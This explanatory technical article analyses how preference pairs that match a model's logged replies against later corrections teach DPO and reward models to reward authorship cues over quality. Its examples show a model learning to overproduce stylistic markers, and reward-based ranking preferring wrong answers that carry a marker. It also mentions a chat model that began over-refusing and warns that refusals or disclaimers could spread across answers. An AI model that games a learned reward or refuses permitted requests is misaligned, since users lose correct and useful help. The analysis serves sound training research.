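# Bias in preference data that pairs a model's logged outputs with later corrections

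## How logged outputs and later corrections become preference pairs

Preference data is training data in which each entry holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to move the model's behaviour closer to what people want. One convenient source of responses is the developer's own records. An answer the model gave earlier becomes the rejected response, and a better answer written later by a person or a stronger model becomes the preferred one. Data built this way is biased because the two responses have different authors. A model trained on it can learn to favour whatever distinguishes the later responses from the logged ones, whether or not that makes an answer better.

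Suppose a customer of a food-delivery app complains that dinner is late. The model handling the chat checks a status tool, which returns only "not picked up", and tells the customer that the restaurant is still preparing the food. The tool's output does not support that claim, because the food may be ready and waiting for a courier. A reviewer later writes a better reply, which says only that no courier has collected the order yet. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this tool result and unsupported claim as an example when explaining how Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, retrains its customer-service model on the model's own failures.

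The model's reply is the *logged response*, and the reviewer's version is the *correction*. Together with the prompt, they make a *corrected pair*. The prompt is all the input the model had when it answered (the complaint, the earlier conversation, the tool's output). The *logging policy* is the model version, with its sampling settings, that produced the logged response. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions.

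### From pairs to a training signal

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a link between "this response won" and some quantity that training can raise. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

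P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. The errors are assumed to be independent and to follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. A pair therefore shows which response was preferred, but not whether that response was good.

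A *reward model* is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until it gives preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones. They do this by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

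Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the same goal as the reinforcement-learning recipe. They want the highest average reward, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the trained model π and a fixed *reference model* π_ref. That problem has an exact solution:

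π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

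L = −E [ log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ) ]

The quantity β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] is the *implicit reward*. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than under the reference model, and negative when less likely.

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The trained model starts out identical to it, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the implicit reward of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by σ( implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺ ). This weight starts at one half, rises toward one if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and falls toward zero as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin.

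β sets the price of leaving the reference model. In the exact solution, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by e^(1/β). With β = 1 that is a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used for its Llama 3 models according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is about 22,000.

If each reply in the delivery pair is 50 tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one, then raising the modelled preference for the correction from 50% to 88% takes only a small change per token. The gap in implicit reward must reach 2, which requires a total shift of 20 in the log-ratios at β = 0.1. Spread evenly over the 100 tokens, this shift makes each token of the correction about 22% likelier and each token of the logged response about 18% less likely. Many slight changes in wording can therefore reduce the loss as much as one large change in content.

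### On-policy and off-policy text

A response is *on-policy* if it is a sample from the model in training, and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else. In the standard DPO recipe, people compare two responses sampled from the reference model, so both are on-policy when training starts. Rafailov and colleagues recognized that developers would rather reuse existing datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they advise first fitting a reference model to the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

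Corrected pairs depart from the recipe because the correction is off-policy from the start and the logged response can become off-policy as the model is updated. A reviewer wrote the correction, and the model might never have produced it in any number of attempts. The delivery reply was on-policy on the day the model gave it, but after a few updates the model may no longer be likely to answer that way. Meta kept this drift small over six rounds of training by using mainly the newest batches of preference data for DPO, while its reward model trained on everything collected so far.

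### Where corrections come from

The easiest corrections to collect come from users. For example, someone asks a writing assistant for an email, dislikes the draft, and edits it before sending. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats the edited text as preferred to the draft and applies DPO, among other methods. The paper notes that these pairs differ from ordinary preference data because only the draft was sampled from the model.

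Paid annotators also rewrite answers. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators compared two responses and then, for some prompts, improved the one they preferred by editing it or telling the model what to change. Those prompts then had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger public collection from NVIDIA, one group of annotators wrote feedback on model responses and another group used it to edit 14,461 of them. NVIDIA used the edits to train an editing model, but each record contains both the original and the edited response, which together form a corrected pair. The edits also reflect the annotators' habits. Coding answers grew by 782 characters on average, from roughly 2,240 to 3,030, probably because annotators added comments and handled edge cases, while answers on general topics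 grew by only 34.

A stronger model can do the editing instead. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping most of the text. In one answer about a table of restaurants, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number in Paris from two to three.

More often, the stronger model writes its own answer without seeing the weaker one. The best-known dataset of this type is Intel's orca_dpo_pairs. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 supplied the preferred answers and LLaMA-13B the rejected ones. Nobody compared the answers one by one, because the labels were based on which model wrote each answer.

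*Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software maker Argilla, gives a rough estimate of how often that label was right. Argilla shuffled the two answers in each of the 12,859 pairs and asked a version of GPT-4 to score both. The rejected answer scored higher in about 2,000 pairs and the two tied in about 4,000, so the preferred answer scored higher in only slightly more than half of the dataset. A model from the same family as the judge wrote the preferred answers, so any bias toward that family's prose would have made the judge miss wrong labels rather than dispute correct ones.

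Argilla then removed the ties, the pairs whose winner scored below 8, and the prompts that overlapped with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than the same model trained on the full dataset. The comparison does not separate the effects of correcting labels and applying the other filters, but it shows that more than half of the data was unnecessary.

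The practice has continued with other models. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which describes language tutors for low-resource languages, took its preferred responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones from small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

Finally, developers can pair demonstrations with the model's own samples. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called SPIN that needs no preference labels. For each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset, the current model generates a response, and training teaches it to prefer the response already in the dataset. The updated model then generates new responses, and the process repeats. The preferred text isn't strictly a correction, since it existed before the model's response, but the model's response is still the rejected one in each pair. A follow-up, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026),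 lists two weaknesses of SPIN: optimization becomes unstable over the rounds, and the training reward is a ratio between two models' probabilities, whereas generation depends only on the trained model's probabilities.

Human-written text can also differ too much from what a model would write. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, wanted the small chat model of the video platform Bilibili to refuse unsafe requests. When they paired refusals written by people with the model's own responses, the model started refusing too often and lost abilities it had already learned. They attributed this to the low probability the model assigned to the human refusals. In the version they kept, the model wrote the preferred refusals itself, under a special instruction.

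### Judged pairs, and why developers want corrections anyway

The alternative is the *judged pair*: two responses drawn from the same model, with a judge or reward model deciding which is preferred. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, describes a current method. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. For most of the data, a judge model scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the highest and lowest scorers became the pair. The developers discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that length would not indicate which was preferred. Length here is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the preferred response in the data but is not why that response is better. Judged pairs can contain many spurious cues, but authorship cannot be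 one of them because the same model wrote both responses.

Customer service teams can collect similar comparisons during live work. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Airbnb customer support staff two suggested replies in random order and recorded which they preferred, across more than 5,000 cases. The two suggestions could come from different models, so these are not judged pairs in the strict sense. But either suggestion could be preferred, and a staff member had to read both to choose.

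But a judge can only choose among the model's own outputs. If all four samples in the delivery case falsely claim that the kitchen is still at work, the judge will pick the most polite of four false replies. A reviewer who edits the reply can remove the claim. Meta faced this problem when it taught Llama 3 to use tools. Annotators normally chose between two messages, but if both had major problems, they edited one instead. The strongest argument for collecting corrections is that they can contain a fact, a piece of reasoning or a tone that the model has not yet produced.

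Corrections can also cost less than hired annotation. Annotators need payment and usually a quality check, while users edit text as part of their own work and, as Misra and colleagues add, have a stake in getting it right. Getting an answer from a stronger model takes one query. The saving is smaller where a company has to look for the mistakes first. Keeta runs an inspection system around the clock and has an independent verifier approve each repair. Corrections also focus on the model's failures. A decent model answers most random prompts acceptably, whereas each of Keeta's repairs begins at the exact point where the model first went wrong in a reply that failed a real customer.

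In the delivery pair, the important difference between the correction and the logged response is the unsupported claim about the kitchen. But the two also differ in length, greeting, how soon the apology comes, and other features of the reviewer's writing. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, so it falls whichever of these differences the model learns. If either author could have written either side of a pair, the incidental differences would tend to cancel over thousands of pairs. Llama 3's three-way rankings help slightly, since the middle response wins one comparison and loses another, but the edited response wins every comparison it enters. In plain corrected pairs, the corrector wrote every preferred response and the model wrote every rejected one. A rule that only recognizes the author would therefore rank every pair correctly, no matter how many more pairs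 of this kind were collected.

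## What the pairs measure when the author decides the label

A Bradley–Terry reward scores each response separately, from its text alone, so it cannot implement the rule "prefer whatever the reviewer wrote". It can approximate the rule by giving higher scores to text that the reviewer was more likely than the model to write. Up to a constant, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of the reviewer's probability of writing the response divided by the model's.

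### Deriving the ratio

Let h(y | x) be the probability that the corrector answers prompt x with response y, and μ(y | x) the probability that the logging policy does. We assume the two write independently. This assumption fails when the corrector edits the logged reply, a case discussed in the next section.

Now shuffle a corrected pair, so that the order gives nothing away, and call the two texts a and b. If a is the correction, the chance of seeing these two texts is h(a)μ(b). If b is the correction, it is h(b)μ(a). The two cases were equally likely before anyone read the texts, so Bayes' rule gives

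P(a is the correction) = h(a)μ(b) / [ h(a)μ(b) + h(b)μ(a) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by h(a)μ(b) turns the right-hand side into

σ( log [ h(a) / μ(a) ] − log [ h(b) / μ(b) ] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward

r(x, y) = log [ h(y | x) / μ(y | x) ] + C(x)

where C(x) can be any amount that depends only on the prompt. In corrected pairs the correction always wins, so the probability of being the correction is also the probability of being preferred. A flexible enough reward model, given enough pairs, will therefore end up at this reward. Quality appears nowhere in the formula. Nor would a test on held-out pairs of the same kind reveal a problem, because no other Bradley–Terry reward predicts their labels better.

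Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *RLVF* for a method that turns one sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the boss, into training pairs. The model's ordinary answer is the rejected response, and its revision based on the feedback is the preferred one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the matching DPO optimum in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by minimizing the loss directly, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The two derivations agree because independent draws from two sources automatically satisfy that model.

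Putting the reward into the exact solution from the previous section gives the policy that DPO aims for:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [ h(y | x) / μ(y | x) ]^(1/β)

If the logs are fresh, the logging policy is also the reference model, so μ = π_ref. With β = 1, μ and π_ref cancel and the optimum is h, so the model imitates the corrector perfectly. With β = 2, the optimum is the normalized geometric mean of h and μ. With β = 0.1, it is proportional to h¹⁰/μ⁹, which greatly exaggerates the corrector's differences from the logging policy.

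Suppose logged answers average 200 words and corrections average 230, and both lengths are normally distributed with the same variance. The log-ratio then rises linearly with length, without limit, and the average length at the optimum is 200 + 30/β words. This matches the corrections' average of 230 words when β = 1, but rises to 260 when β = 0.5 and 500 when β = 0.1.

Stephan and colleagues checked the theory on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and 100 million simulated pairs. The fitted reward matched the log-ratio. With β = 1, the optimal policy was the one that had supplied the preferred actions, and smaller values of β exaggerated the difference between the two sources.

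Language models can also overshoot. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3.2 model on pairs whose preferred response had three bold headings and whose rejected response had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Supervised training on the three-heading responses alone lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. The formula cannot predict the 81.1, since no response on either side had close to that many headings. The model extrapolated from pairs in which the response with more headings was always preferred.

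### A marker and a right answer

Suppose the logged answers are correct 60% of the time, and 5% of them carry a stylistic marker, say a closing offer of further help. The corrections are correct 90% of the time, and 90% of them carry the marker. Within each source, correctness and the marker are independent. Suppose also that the two authors differ in no other way. There are then four types of response:

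| Response | Share of corrections | Share of logged responses | Ratio h/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, marked | 81% | 3% | 27 |
| Wrong, marked | 9% | 2% | 4.5 |
| Right, plain | 9% | 57% | 0.16 |
| Wrong, plain | 1% | 38% | 0.03 |

The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 among corrections and 1.5 to 1 in the log, an odds ratio of 6. The odds of the marker, closing with the offer, are 9 to 1 among corrections and 1 to 19 in the log, an odds ratio of 171. The reward is therefore log 6, about 1.8, for a correct answer and log 171, about 5.1, for the marker. Under this reward, a wrong answer with the marker has a probability of 171/177, or about 0.97, of being preferred to a correct answer without it.

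With fresh logs and β = 1, DPO's optimum reproduces the correctors' odds of 9 to 1 on both features. With β = 0.5, it squares each odds ratio. The marker's odds become 171²/19, about 1,539 to 1, so nearly every answer ends with the offer. The odds of an accurate answer also rise to 54 to 1, compared with the correctors' 9 to 1. A polite closing line might be acceptable in exchange for that accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to a disclaimer, an apology or a refusal, which do harm when they appear everywhere.

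Two common practices push the optimum further. One is reusing old logs. If the current model already closes half its answers with the offer, training on the old pairs still multiplies the offer's odds by 171, so even β = 1 gives 171 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The other is fitting the reference model to the preferred responses before running DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues advise. If that works perfectly, π_ref equals h before preference training. The optimum with β = 1 is then h·(h/μ), which counts the corrector's habits twice and brings the offer's odds back to 1,539 to 1.

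Real responses differ in far more than two features. If an author's habits make each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, those tokens together become about 17,000 times more likely, while being right contributes a factor of 6.

### Other losses, same ratio

Changing the loss function does not remove the problem. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that DPO belongs to a whole family of losses with the same optimum. They start from an equation that needs neither a reward model nor the normalizing term Z(x):

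π*(y⁺) / π*(y⁻) = [ π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻) ] · [ P(y⁺ beats y⁻) / P(y⁻ beats y⁺) ]^(1/β)

Here π* is the optimal policy, and the last bracket is the odds that one response beats the other in the data. Training should make the model's ratio match those odds. The method, Bregman preference optimization, measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and a tangent to it. The curve for logistic regression gives DPO. Other curves give losses that statisticians already used to estimate density ratios.

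For any single pair, all these losses push the model in the same direction, though with different strength. The choice of loss matters in practice because models have limited capacity and training never quite reaches the optimum. Kim and colleagues used the version they recommend to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark. But in corrected pairs, the odds in the last bracket are the odds of authorship, which are 28.5 to 1 for the wrong marked answer against the right plain one. Every loss in the family trains the model to reproduce that figure. *TokenRatio* (2026) extends ratio matching to single tokens, which makes the comparison finer, but it takes its labels from the same pairs.

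Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work in the opposite direction: they fix a target policy π* and ask what data would teach it. Their central object, the Differential Information Distribution, is the ratio π*/π_ref, rescaled to sum to one, and it describes what has to change. For example, if the update only needs to make safe sentences more likely, the Differential Information Distribution is the distribution of safe sentences.

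They assume that the preferred responses come, at least roughly, from the reference model, and derive where the rejected ones should come from:

π_rejected(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β

Setting h to π_ref and μ to π_rejected in the DPO optimum above gives the same equation. Researchers have disagreed about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the preferred ones or only slightly different. On this account, the distance matters less than the direction. Rejected responses should differ from the reference model in exactly the ways the target does, but in the opposite direction. If the target is 90% correct and keeps the marker at 5%, the rejected responses should also carry the marker 5% of the time. With a 60% correct reference model and β = 0.1, the rejected responses should be correct about 56% of the time.

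Corrected pairs reverse this arrangement, because the logged response comes from the reference model and the preferred one does not. Solving for the distribution of preferred responses, h, gives h ∝ π_ref·(π*/π_ref)^β. For a model to reach 90% accuracy with β = 0.1, the ideal corrections would be right only 64% of the time. This figure shows how strongly such a small β multiplies any difference between the two sides, and isn't a realistic target for corrections.

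In a synthetic test built to meet their condition, Won and colleagues found that DPO recovered the target policy better than four rival objectives. They then trained a Mistral model on two real instruction-following datasets. A separate reward model scored standard DPO higher than a variant that leaves the reference model out of its reward. They conclude that the preferences in these datasets describe a change to the reference model better than they describe the target policy itself. This evidence is indirect, since keeping the reference model in the loss could help for other reasons.

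### Imitation on purpose

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method that pairs demonstrations with the model's own samples, treats the author ratio as the right target. It is meant to make the model write like its training data. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* proves that the optimum of one round is

p_new ∝ p_old · ( p_data / p_old )^(1/λ)

with λ in the role of β. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the process has nowhere better to go. That is the method's fixed point.

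Whether repeated rounds close the gap between model and data depends on λ. If each round ran all the way to its optimum, it would multiply the remaining gap, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. The gap would halve each round with λ = 2 and close in one round with λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the model would overshoot by as much as it fell short before, so the marker's odds in the example would swing between 1 to 19 and 1,539 to 1 indefinitely. Below 0.5, the swings would grow. Actual training is more stable because it stops well short of these optima. According to the paper, a larger λ makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

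The SPIN experiments began with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already fine-tuned on the same data, and used 50,000 of the prompts. After four rounds, the model's average on six leaderboard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added progressively less. Further supervised training on the data gained less than 1%. One round of SPIN did about as well as DPO training on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

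The paper describes its preferred responses as human data, but the dialogues in this dataset came from OpenAI's Turbo models, so one model was learning to write like another. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The original model gave percentages that were probably invented. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then named buses as the usual choice. After one round of training, the model dropped the percentages and opened with a similar disclaimer. It had learned both better content and a stock phrase, which the training signal does not distinguish.

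SPIN was less steady in later experiments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SPACE* that its average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. They argue that once a generated response is identical to the one in the dataset, the loss becomes a constant and any model minimizes it. That is true of identical texts, but two independent samples from the same distribution are rarely identical. Averaged over such samples, the loss is still lowest where the model matches the data, so the argument does not fully explain the drop. Their alternative classifies each response separately as real or generated instead of comparing the two, though its optimum is still the distribution of the data. It trained more steadily and, with 50,000 real responses, beat supervised training on 200,000.

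SPIN's developers accept that the training data limits how good the model can get. Anyone who uses the method has decided that the preferred author is worth copying, including the author's habits. A developer who collects corrections usually wants the model to learn the repairs, but hasn't decided that it should also copy the corrector's habits.

### Is it harmless to imitate a good corrector?

If the corrections are good, a model that learns to write like the corrector should be good too. The best support for this view comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied a form of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed while the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. The gradient then nearly equals that of supervised training on the preferred responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This happens because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages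 to zero over its own samples, so to a first approximation the rejected responses contribute nothing.

Their experiments support this. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that initially scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 reached 37.6 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with supervised training. In ordinary DPO, improving the preferred responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected responses while keeping the preferred ones fixed only moved the score between 33.6 and 36.5.

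Stored logs behave differently because nobody refreshes them. The result still holds at the first step, where DPO on fresh logs moves the model just as supervised training on the corrections would. But as the model changes, the logged responses stop being samples from it. The rejected side then no longer cancels, so training pushes the model away from the log as well as toward the corrector. This extra push carries the model past h when β is below 1.

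The log ratio log h/μ measures the quality q(x, y) of a response in one case, when h is proportional to μ·exp(c·q) for some positive c. The corrector would have to write as if sampling from the logging policy and keeping better answers more often. Two equally good answers would then get the same reward, however they were phrased. In the example, the marker would have to be equally common in the logged outputs and the corrections. Judged pairs have a similar property by design.

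Labels based on the source of each answer can come close to measuring quality when the two sources have similar habits. Geng and colleagues took answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as preferred and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, without using a judge. They used these pairs to train the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. The Tülu model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached when trained on a dataset that GPT-4o had judged. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 57.5, so imitation cannot explain the gain. The two Qwen models' answers evidently differed mostly in quality, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. A GPT-4 judge agreed with a much smaller share of the labels in Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, where the preferred and rejected answers came from different model families.

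But a good corrector was not enough. Tülu got worse when it was trained on preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion version. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. Logged responses avoid this problem as long as the model has not become much worse since it wrote them.

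Limited model capacity can also distort the result. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when a model cannot represent the true reward exactly, DPO fits the closest reward the model can represent, giving the most weight to the most frequent comparisons. Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. Increasing the model's single parameter raises the first response's probability and lowers the second's. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO increases the parameter, and the second response, which is the best, loses probability. Average reward falls below its level before training, even with unlimited data that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that training can get closer to the policy that two-stage reinforcement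 learning would find. With corrected pairs, that policy would itself be optimal for the author ratio.

In the marker example, a reward based only on the marker would rank 92.5% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, while one based only on correctness would rank 65% correctly. Using both gives 94.6%, so once a model has learned the marker, learning what makes an answer right improves its accuracy by about two percentage points.

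Stopping training early does not solve this problem. At the start of training, each feature's weight grows in proportion to the difference between how often it appears in the corrections and in the logged outputs. That difference is 85 percentage points for the marker and 30 for correctness, so if both are equally easy to learn, the marker's weight grows nearly three times as fast. Geng and colleagues do find a useful stopping point in a simplified mathematical model, before the student absorbs the errors of the sources it learns from. But their guarantee requires that those errors not reinforce the student's own, and a habit found in 90% of corrections is not a random error of that kind.

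The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network shares its parameters across all of them. Stephan and colleagues tested plain DPO on 100 pieces of feedback, using only pairs for prompts where the feedback applied. The model's adherence score was 0.326 on those prompts, and its behaviour shifted by 0.517 on prompts where the feedback did not apply. When they also trained the model to keep its original answers on such prompts, the shift fell to 0.150 and adherence rose to 0.563.

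Using the reward to rank new outputs does the most direct damage. The reward then acts as a discriminator, a classifier that separates one author's outputs from the other's. Suppose a developer samples several answers from the logging policy in the marker example and keeps the one with the highest reward. A single sample is right 60% of the time, and the best of four is right 91% of the time. The best of sixteen is right only 83% of the time, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a marked answer, and a wrong marked answer outranks every right plain one. A reward for correctness alone would pick a right answer 97% of the time from four samples and almost always from sixteen.

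## What an edit says about preference, and which outputs get edited

The formula in the previous section assumes that the corrector and the model write independently, but an editor starts from the model's text. Someone editing the late-delivery reply may replace the claim about the kitchen and keep the greeting, the apology and most of the wording. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives response y to prompt x turns it into y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ = y.

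Bayes' rule works as before. For a shuffled pair of texts a and b, the odds that b is the edited version are

[ μ(a | x) · q(b | x, a) ] / [ μ(b | x) · q(a | x, b) ]

The numerator is the chance that the model wrote a and the user turned it into b, and the denominator is the chance of the reverse. If the user ignores the draft, q(b | x, a) equals h(b | x), and the odds reduce to the earlier ratio of h/μ for the two texts.

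When a user edits a model's output, the text they leave alone appears on both sides of the preference pair and largely cancels in the DPO loss. The pair therefore lacks many of the differences found between texts by two independent authors. The remaining differences are the changes the user chose to make, whether to fix errors or to suit their taste.

### Better than the draft, but not the best

Users tend to stop editing when the text is good enough. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a theory around this behavior. In each round t, a system receives a context x_t (such as a search query) and presents an object y_t (such as a ranked list of results). The user returns an improved object ȳ_t. The user's utility function U measures how good each object is, but the system never observes its values. The returned object only has to have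 higher utility than the one presented, and may be much worse than the best possible object, y*_t.

The theory grades feedback by how much of the possible improvement the user delivers:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α · [ U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ] − ξ_t

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the slack ξ_t ≥ 0 covers rounds in which the user's edit closes less than that fraction of the gap between the draft and the best reply, or makes the draft worse. If the draft is worth 40 points, the edited reply 55 and the best reply 100, the edit closes a quarter of the gap, so α = 0.25 requires no slack.

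Their simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), with unknown weights w*. It starts with all its own weights at zero and presents the object that scores highest. After each round, it adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts those of its own version. Its average regret, meaning the utility it loses per round compared with always presenting the best object, obeys

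REG_T ≤ (1/αT) · Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where T is the number of rounds and R is the largest possible length of a feature vector. With no slack, regret falls toward zero even if users only ever close a quarter of the gap. A small α slows learning down without changing where it ends. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

Their evidence that users return something better comes from an earlier study in which 16 students answered ten questions using Google. The researchers treated clicks as edits by moving every result a student clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors ranked the same results by relevance. Judged against the assessors' rankings, the click-based ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, so about one in seven of the changes in quality was for the worse. Most of the other cases were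 ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The preferences inferred from clicks stayed accurate for students who received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

The guarantee depends on presenting a new object in every round. Suppose a few terse users teach the system to drop greetings. Its next answers have no greeting, the users who want one add it back, and the weight on greetings recovers. In the proof, this limits how fast the weights can grow, because the system always presents the output that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's version never scores higher. But a stored draft is no longer the highest-scoring output, and repeated passes over the same log keep adding the same difference to the weights.

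### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues ask what users would have to be like for DPO on edits to be justified. They define the cost c(x, y) of a response as the average edit distance between it and the user's version. Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace. Their target policy is the exact solution from the first section, with −c as the reward:

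π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( −c(x, y) / τ )

Their name for τ is β, but a separate letter keeps it apart from the β in the DPO loss. They then assume that users satisfy what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the target policy is ten times as likely to produce y′ as y, users must be ten times as likely to turn y into y′ as to turn y′ into y. Substituting this into the odds above, with drafts sampled from the reference model (μ = π_ref), gives

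P(y′ preferred to y | x) = σ( [ c(x, y) − c(x, y′) ] / τ )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward −c/τ, so the response that needs less editing has the higher reward. DPO therefore has a well-defined target even though a user wrote one side of every pair.

Up to a constant, the same reward equals log(π*/π_ref), which has the form of the author ratio in the previous section with π* in place of h. Under the balance equation, if the model drew its drafts from π*, the edited versions would also follow π*. DPO thus compares the distribution that repeated editing would eventually reach with the one that produced the logged drafts.

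In the earlier example, 5% of drafts close with an offer of further help. If users add the offer to 10% of the drafts that lack it and delete it from 20% of the drafts that have it, 13.5% of the texts contain it after one round of editing. After many rounds, the share would settle at one third, where additions and deletions cancel out. Supervised training on the texts from the first round trains the model to include the offer 13.5% of the time. The DPO optimum is 33% with β = 1 and 83% with β = 0.5. Exceeding the rate in the edited texts is useful when the feature is accuracy and each user fixes only some of the errors, but not when it is a verbal habit like this one.

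To show that the balance equation can hold, Misra and colleagues construct a user who returns the best response with a fixed probability and every other response with the same smaller probability, whatever the draft was. This user is not really editing, because the draft has no effect on the response. With such a corrector, the balance equation forces π* to equal h, so the corrector already writes exactly as the ideal model should. The example therefore rules out, by assumption, any gap between the corrector's habits and what users want.

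The equation fails for a careful editor. Suppose reviewers change the unsupported claim about the kitchen to the accurate statement 30% of the time, and the model is equally likely to write either version. If reviewers make the reverse change once in a thousand times, the gap in reward is log 300, or about 5.7. If they make it once in a million, the gap is 12.6. If they never make it, the label is certain and the gap is infinite. The gap therefore depends on slips too rare for most logs to record. The assumptions also contradict each other if reviewers never slip, because the balance equation gives the false reply zero probability under π*, while the formula for π* gives positive probability to every response the reference model can write.

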